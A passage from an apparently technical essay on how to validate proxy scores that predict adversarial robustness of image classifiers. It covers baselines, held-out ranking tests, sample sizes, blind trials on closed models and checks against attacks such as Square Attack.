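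With several baselines, researchers predict both the score and robust accuracy from all of them, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors. Each baseline removes one degree of freedom, so using three raises the number of models required from 25 to 28.

Held-out ranking error is closer to what an evaluator cares about. Researchers fit one formula that predicts robust accuracy from the baselines alone and another that also uses the score. They apply both to models from training methods left out of the fitting and count how often each formula puts two models in the wrong order. The score passes if adding it lowers this error by more than chance would explain.

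Kim and colleagues did something similar for the robust generalization gap. They repeatedly fitted a formula on part of their collection and tested it on the rest. With the loss on attacked images as the only predictor, the average τ was 0.72, which means about 14% of pairs were in the wrong order if there were no ties. Adding the norm of the input gradient raised τ to 0.77 and lowered that share to about 12%. This improvement is smaller than the standard deviation across the five test sets, which was at least 0.10.

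Each baseline should get the same number of queries as the score. Otherwise the score might do better only because it used more data. One CIFAR brittle-score takes 3 million queries, so the noise test could use 1,000 noisy copies of each of 3,000 images, spread over several noise levels. Square Attack should get the same number, since an evaluator could run it instead of computing the score.

Scores based on explanation stability also need to be compared with the share of predictions that stay the same when images are altered. That share takes one query per altered image to measure and might be a better sign of robustness than the explanations. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar measure stability only on images whose predicted class stays the same after a change such as rotation or added noise. This makes sense for judging an explanation method, because an explanation should change when the prediction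 does. But when the goal is to judge a model's robustness, it excludes the model's failures. If a rotation changes a fragile model's answer on 90 of 100 images, only the other ten count towards its stability.

Their figures for this share are doubtful, though. They report that a shift of 20 pixels left the predicted class unchanged on at most 0.6% of images in any test. No dataset had more than 40,000 images, so that would be at most 240 images, but they also report at least 553 such images in every test.

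### How three scores do so far

No one has applied the whole protocol to the brittle-score, the GREAT Score or explanation stability, but existing results settle some of the steps.

| Step | Brittle-score | GREAT Score | Explanation stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed in advance | No norm or cap in the hypothesis | ℓ2 norm fixed, but temperature and output type chosen afterwards | Differs from study to study |
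| Strong reference | Yes, from RobustBench | Yes on CIFAR-10; wrong norm on ImageNet | Mostly random changes or weak attacks |
| At least 25 varied models | No, six at most per dataset | No, 17 on CIFAR-10, all defended | No, usually two to six |
| Separate test models | No | No, same 17 for tuning and testing | No |
| Rescaled outputs | Fails if computed from logits or probabilities | Fails | Passes if it uses only the order of weights computed from logits |
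| Error bars | None | A very loose guarantee | Rare |
| Added value | Untested | Doubtful, since it is close to mean confidence | Untested |

One measure in the large study by Kim and colleagues, the correct class's average lead over its closest rival, is almost the same as the GREAT Score. Its τ with robust accuracy was −0.14, so networks with larger leads tended to be slightly less robust. This doesn't refute the GREAT Score, because the study used training images and ℓ∞ attacks, while the GREAT Score uses generated images and targets ℓ2 robustness. But a ranking that assumes a larger lead means more robustness needs better evidence than results from 17 networks.

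The brittle-score would be the easiest of the three to test properly, because Kim and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, and RobustBench has enough defended CIFAR-10 networks to meet the sample-size requirement. To pass the rescaling control, its formula would first have to change, for example by dividing each image's LIME weights by the margin on the logit scale.

### From open models to a closed one

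Even if a score passed every test on open models, an evaluator who used it on a closed model would have to assume that the closed model resembles the open ones in whatever makes the score work. That assumption could be wrong, because the model's owner may have used an unpublished training method, put a filter in front of the model or altered the probabilities it returns.

Researchers can test part of this assumption with a blind trial. One team puts open models, including some that no one used to develop the score, behind an interface like a commercial one, with rounded outputs and query limits. A second team sees only the interface and predicts each model's robust accuracy. The first team then reveals the results of white-box attacks.

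The number of separate developers matters more here than the number of models. If the predictions are good enough for all the models from ten developers, the failure rate for new developers could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 developers and no failures, this limit falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the closed model's developer is a random draw from the same population as the tested developers, which may not be true of a company with a secret training method.

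| What the score has passed | What an evaluator could then conclude about an API-only model |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs with new seeds and images | The score is repeatable, but it may not measure robustness |
| Tests on separate open models, with controls | Which models to attack first |
| Added-value tests | The score is worth its queries, alongside the baselines |
| Blind trials across many developers | A provisional ranking of similar models, with a known error rate |
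| Tests on successive versions of models | An update may have weakened the model, so it needs a new attack |
| Deliberate attempts to fool the score | The ranking may hold even if the owner wants a good score |
| A proof that covers the deployed model | A guaranteed minimum perturbation |

Each conclusion applies only to the kind of data and threat model tested. A score that passed on photographs at 8/255 would provide no evidence about a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks. To validate a score for chatbots, researchers would have to repeat the process on open language models, state which changes to the prompt are allowed, and use a strong attack as the reference.

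For a closed model, the evaluator can still check whether a predicted robust accuracy is too high, because the model's accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Suppose the score predicts a robust accuracy of about 60%, with an error of at most ten points. If Square Attack reduces the model's accuracy to 30% under the same threat model, the prediction is wrong. The prediction could still be right if the attack leaves 75%.
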